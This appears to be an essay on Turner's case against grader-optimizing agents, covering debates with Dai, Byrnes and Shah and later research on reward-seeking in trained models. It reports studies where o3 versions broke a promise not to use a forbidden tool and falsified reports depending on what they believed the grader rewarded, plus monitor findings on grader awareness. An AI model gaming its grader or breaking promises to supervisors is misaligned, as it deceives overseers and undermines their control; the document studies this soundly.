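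Turner's other, more awkward concession is that one of a person's desires can shape a plan to appeal to another. He thinks of a person as a collection of desires, each of which influences decisions in certain situations. In his example, a desire for luxury goods proposes buying a golden laptop and appeals to the person's altruism by emphasizing that the purchase would stimulate the economy and so help people. Turner notes that this is "more commonly known as motivated reasoning", and he thinks it should disappear once an agent is clever enough for its desires to reach a settlement with one another.

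Here the search and the evaluator it targets are in the same person's head. Many people will recognize this from late evenings on their phones, when they think of a good reason for another half hour suspiciously easily. Phone Dashboard users had reached something like Turner's settlement when they set their limits, but they then extended them often. Some of the extensions were surely for good reasons, but probably not all. People are more intelligent than other animals and still talk themselves into things, so the human example doesn't particularly support the idea that intelligence cures the problem. Much greater intelligence might cure it, but it might also make an agent better at rationalizing.

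In an earlier online discussion of whether people share the safety problems of machine learning systems, one participant said that quick intuition and slow reasoning can act as a partial safeguard by checking each other. When they disagree, we feel confused and may stop. The participant thought this often protects people from other people but would probably fail against much stronger optimization. It also fails when intuition and reasoning err in the same direction, as they do for the buyer of the golden laptop.

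### The exchange with Wei Dai

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has long written about AI safety, questioned the human example in comments on the essay that introduced the two children.

Turner imagined a grader made of people with enhanced abilities, who think about a plan for 5,000 years and then write down how many diamonds it would produce. He thought some plan would still trick them into writing an enormous number. Dai replied that in their place he would spend the first 4,999 years carefully improving himself and his AI helpers, and if he still could not evaluate the plan safely, he would return an error without looking at it. Turner answered that unless the whole procedure was perfectly robust, "you get hacked".

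Dai also worried about competition, arguing that an AI system that takes the best of all possible plans will beat a rival with the same resources that doesn't. Turner thought this was backwards, because an agent that considers every plan has to spend effort defending its judgment against its own search. He thought a wiser agent would close off large parts of the search and use that effort elsewhere.

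Dai objected that an agent that closes off part of the search still picks the best of the remaining plans, and one of those may be misleading. He said people do what Turner recommends and still get scammed, and still invent or join cults and crazy ideologies. Turner replied that he usually considers at most three plans, and that most of the work is in generating those plans. He added that most scams and cults involve outside optimizers, since other people are shaping the ideas to win over their victims. Dai replied that many such religions and ideologies come from people sincerely trying to answer hard questions. He tentatively gave Scientology as an example of one deliberately designed to win people over.

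The argument about religion led Turner to think that dangerous thoughts were more common than he had assumed, and he asked for something to read. Dai suggested the history of the Heaven's Gate cult and the Victorian book *Extraordinary Popular Delusions and the Madness of Crowds*, which he had not read himself. But Turner also said that the major religions had presumably gone through a selection process that nobody had to plan. As with cuckoo calls, the versions that succeed in winning and keeping believers spread, and the others die out.

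Dai and Turner could both be right about the same movement. A founder who sincerely reasons his way to a false and harmful doctrine has been misled by one of his own thoughts, as Dai says. Someone who joins a century later meets a version that has survived because it persuades people, as Turner says. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the harm comes from each stage.

Turner did not think that people's weakness for such ideas affected his original point that anyone who builds an agent to search for the highest-graded plan will fail. Dai replied that people are unsafe even though they are not built that way. He argued that they search only a little, yet their societies regularly come up with dangerous ideas. An AI system as capable as a whole society would have to do as much thinking, so it might come across as many dangerous ideas. Suppose, for illustration, that one plan in a million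 is so misleading that whoever considers it adopts it, and that a person seriously considers ten plans a day for fifty years.

| Who does the thinking | Plans considered | Misleading plans adopted, on average |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 182,500 | 0.18 |
| A million people | 182.5 billion | 182,500 |
| An AI system that thinks as much as a million people but steers clear of 99.9% of misleading plans | 182.5 billion | About 180 |

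One person has roughly a 17 per cent chance of ever adopting such a plan. The AI system is a thousand times more careful but adopts about 180 of them. Turner's reflective agent belongs in the bottom row, and its safety depends on how fast its caution improves as it thinks more. The harm each mistake does also matters. When one member of a society adopts a terrible plan, the others can often stop him, but there might be nobody who can stop a sufficiently powerful AI system. Dai added that such a system's unfamiliar thoughts might be more dangerous, on average, than ordinary human ones.

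None of this refutes Turner's original point, because a sincere founder is not a grader-optimizer. But Dai has shown that an agent can avoid grader-optimization and still be unsafe because of its own planning, not because of any company. He proposes working out what correct reasoning consists of, so that people and AI systems can consider any plan safely, or at least know which plans are dangerous to think about.

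The two also disagreed about an analogy with charitable giving. Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter, had compared Turner's setup to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. Dai developed the comparison by pointing out that grant funders read far more proposals than a typical donor, and that some applicants write whatever they think will win the money. He argued that funders recognize this danger and make their evaluations harder to fool, and that nobody concludes grant-making is doomed.

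Turner replied that funders do this because the world already contains people who want money and status. Anyone designing a system for doing good from scratch would be foolish to fill it with applicants who only wanted a high score from the funders, particularly if the applicants would one day be clever enough to write out the funders' decision procedure as a program. The analogy does show that a fallible grader can be useful when applicants are about as clever as the funders, write only a few drafts and want a good reputation afterwards. It is less reassuring about applicants who are much cleverer and can try a million drafts.

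### Whether people choose by maximizing a grade

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for insights into AI safety, objected more directly to the human example. He wrote that human brains more or less choose by optimizing the output of a grader that evaluates plans. If so, people cannot serve as an example of agents that choose in some other way.

Turner disagreed strongly. He said that searching every possible plan for the one a person's desires would rate highest would probably produce a garbage plan in which the person lay twitching on the floor. People do not end up like that, so they cannot be carrying out that search.

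Byrnes's later account removes most of the disagreement. People do what they feel motivated to do, which is close to a tautology, and in that sense a grader in the brain steers every choice. The claim that people think about how to produce the feeling of motivation, and then do whatever will produce it, is separate and usually false. It describes a certain kind of hedonist. A person can have goals about anything in their picture of the world, which includes diamonds and brothers as well as their own mind approving of things. Turner replied that he kept expecting to find the point where they disagreed and never did.

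Another commenter compared the brain to an image generator, which starts from plausible pictures and nudges them towards a description. The brain would likewise start from plausible plans and nudge them towards a goal. The contrast with a full search is easy to see in writing. Ask a language model for a 600-word essay in praise of some company and it will probably produce a normal essay. Search instead for the text that the model considers the most probable praise, and you may well get the word "good" repeated 600 times. (The commenter expected these results and did not report a test.)

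However, the difference is partly one of degree. A participant in the same discussion worked out that sampling plausible plans that meet a goal is closely related to maximizing a score minus a penalty for unusual plans. Developers use the same kind of penalty when they train chatbots on approval. When the penalty is weak, a chatbot whose raters slightly prefer flattery learns to flatter nearly every time. An agent that searches further from familiar plans to find better ones loses some of the same protection.

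That matters because useful planning needs some search. One commenter objected that developers will build systems that look for high-scoring plans because such systems work, so somebody has to work out how to make them safe. Turner replied that he had nothing against planning, only against treating the grade as the goal. But he had no proposal for getting the benefits of search without the risks, and he acknowledged a remaining danger: "if you give value-child bad values, he will kill you".

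### Values can be wrong too

Shah's main objection starts from that danger. Turner's argument compares a flawed grader with a child who has the right values, and Shah asked how the mother instilled those values. She might instead have raised an almost-value-child, who loves challenging work, enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse marks. Similarly, a developer who rewards an AI system for finding diamonds may once reward it for a picture of diamonds without noticing, and the system may come to value pictures. Or it may come to value pretty, transparent rocks, and later fill the universe with quartz. In either case, from the developer's point of view, the system has found an error in her specification just as surely as if it had fooled a grader.

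Turner replied that values do not have to be perfect. Someone who loves sweets might stop salivating at the word and still love sweets. A fanatic for pink diamonds and a fanatic for white ones would both make diamonds if they became superintelligent, but an agent that wants high estimates of diamonds would not. Shah agreed that losing a small piece of a value does little harm, but he worried about acquiring a different value, such as a desire for quartz, which is very different from pink diamonds.

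Foster then explained why Turner's approach might still be better. To get diamonds from a grader-optimizer, developers have to make it care about the grader's output, and they also need a grader it cannot exploit. With an agent that values diamonds, they only have to make it care about diamonds. The agent can work out for itself how to avoid being tricked, since being tricked would leave it with fewer diamonds.

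Shah accepted the form of this argument but doubted that the two tasks were separate. To instil the right value, developers must notice during training when the system does something for the wrong reason. If they can do that reliably, they have most of what they need for a grader that is hard to fool. Foster thought the deeper task was to understand the system's internal reasons for its decisions, which would help with either design. By the end they agreed that the choice between designs was not obvious, though Foster still thought valuing diamonds directly was the more promising target.

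This seems to me the most serious objection, and evidence about snacks and slot machines does not help settle it. Human evolution offers one relevant case. Natural selection favored traits that led to descendants, and it gave people a taste for sugar and sex but little concern for how many great-grandchildren they have. As Turner's argument requires, people mostly do not search for ways to fool their own judgment, but they still have the wrong values by the standard of fitness.

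### Whether training produces grader-seeking anyway

Turner expected that ordinary training mostly would not produce grader-optimizers, and his advice not to build them would matter less if it never did. In his exchange with Shah, he wrote of them, "I think we thankfully won't get them." *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* compares the feedback used in training to a chisel, which does not have to look like the statue. Reward strengthens whatever thinking came before it, and the trained system need not want reward.

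This is difficult to test, because a model that wants to please its grader and a model that wants to help its users behave identically whenever the grader rewards helpfulness. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader. They generated thousands of fake documents, such as style guides and meeting transcripts, and trained two copies of a model on them. One copy learned that the grader prefers, say, double quotation marks in computer code while users prefer single ones. The other learned the reverse. The researchers then set both copies ordinary coding tasks and compared how often each used double quotation marks:

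gap = log-odds of double quotes if the grader prefers them − log-odds if users prefer them

The log-odds of a rate *r* is the natural logarithm of *r*/(1 − *r*). Rates of 80 and 50 per cent would give a log-odds gap of about 1.4. A positive gap means that the model's output agrees with the grader's judgment.

The researchers needed both beliefs at once because models tend to assume that authorities agree. In an early test, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style, concluded that the leadership must endorse European law, and adopted the style.

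They checked the method on three models, trained one to please the grader, one the users and one the leadership. It identified the right target in nearly every comparison. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests. A small lean towards the grader is therefore weak evidence by itself, and changes during training are more informative.

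They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, against the leadership and against European law, though the increase was clear on some tests and small or uncertain on others. When the documents set two of those other authorities against each other, the gap changed comparatively little. If later versions had merely absorbed the documents better, all the gaps should have grown.

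In a test with higher stakes, the model was asked to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, which it needed to finish its task. One set of documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty, and the other set said the opposite.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | How many times higher the odds |
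|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The late version broke its promise about as often before it had read any of the documents, so learning that the grader wanted results did not cause the promise-breaking. The 9 per cent figure is striking because it means the model could keep a promise, and whether it did depended heavily on what it thought would score well. A second test, which tempted the model to falsify reports, gave a similar pattern.

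This is evidence of grader-seeking, but it doesn't show that the model is a grader-optimizer in Turner's sense. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour on a given kind of task. Under this definition, the model might want approval for its own sake or to protect some other goal, and it might also have unrelated aims. The versions tested also lacked the safety training that developers normally add, and o3 is now an old model.

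Newer systems show signs of similar thinking. Højmark and colleagues report, citing Anthropic's documents, that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where the model never mentioned grading. When researchers suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, its training reward fell, which suggests that thinking about the grader had been helping it score well.

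Grader-seeking is easy to confuse with cheating, but *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives an example of each without the other. A program learned to get a high score by steering a boat in circles, which its designers never intended, but it had no concept of a grader. A model might instead consider faking its test results and decide against it because a grader would probably notice. That model behaves as intended but is still seeking reward, like the evaluation-child in his early years at school, when his mother has no complaints.

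*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a blog post about one person's course project, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3 and did not find the increase. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The result is a reason not to assume that all such training has the same effect, though the two models differ in many ways and it is not clear which difference matters.

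Researchers have begun to work out when grader-seeking should spread. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait. For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, the equation takes a simple form:

change in share = *p*(1 − *p*) × (*w*₁ − *w*₀)/*w*

Here *p* is the share of answers with the trait, *w*₁ and *w*₀ are how strongly training favours answers with and without it, and *w* is their average over all answers. Suppose a model thinks about its grader in 20 per cent of its answers, and training favours those answers by 1.2 to 1 because they tend to be better. After one round the share is about 23 per cent, although nobody rewarded thinking about the grader. In a simulation where reward depended only on an answer's quality, traits positively correlated with quality became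 more common and negatively correlated ones became rarer. If no answer has the trait, *p* stays at 0.

Variety in training may matter as well. Checking the ends of a loop helps with one kind of programming task, while working out what the grader will check helps with nearly all of them. *Physics of RL* studies this in a mathematical toy model and finds that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to win out. Enough diversity makes up for such reasoning being very rare at the start, but each tenfold drop in its starting probability requires developers to multiply diversity by roughly the same factor. A toy model cannot show where real systems fall. To help find out, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, so that developers can act on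 the cause.

If these accounts are right, Turner was too hopeful that grader-optimizers would not arise, at least for systems that practise on very many graded tasks. The accounts don't affect his reason for not wanting them. They do make the human example a less reliable guide to what training will produce, because few people grow up with a score attached to almost everything they do. Pupils in very competitive schools probably come closest, and many of them learn to work out what the examiner wants.
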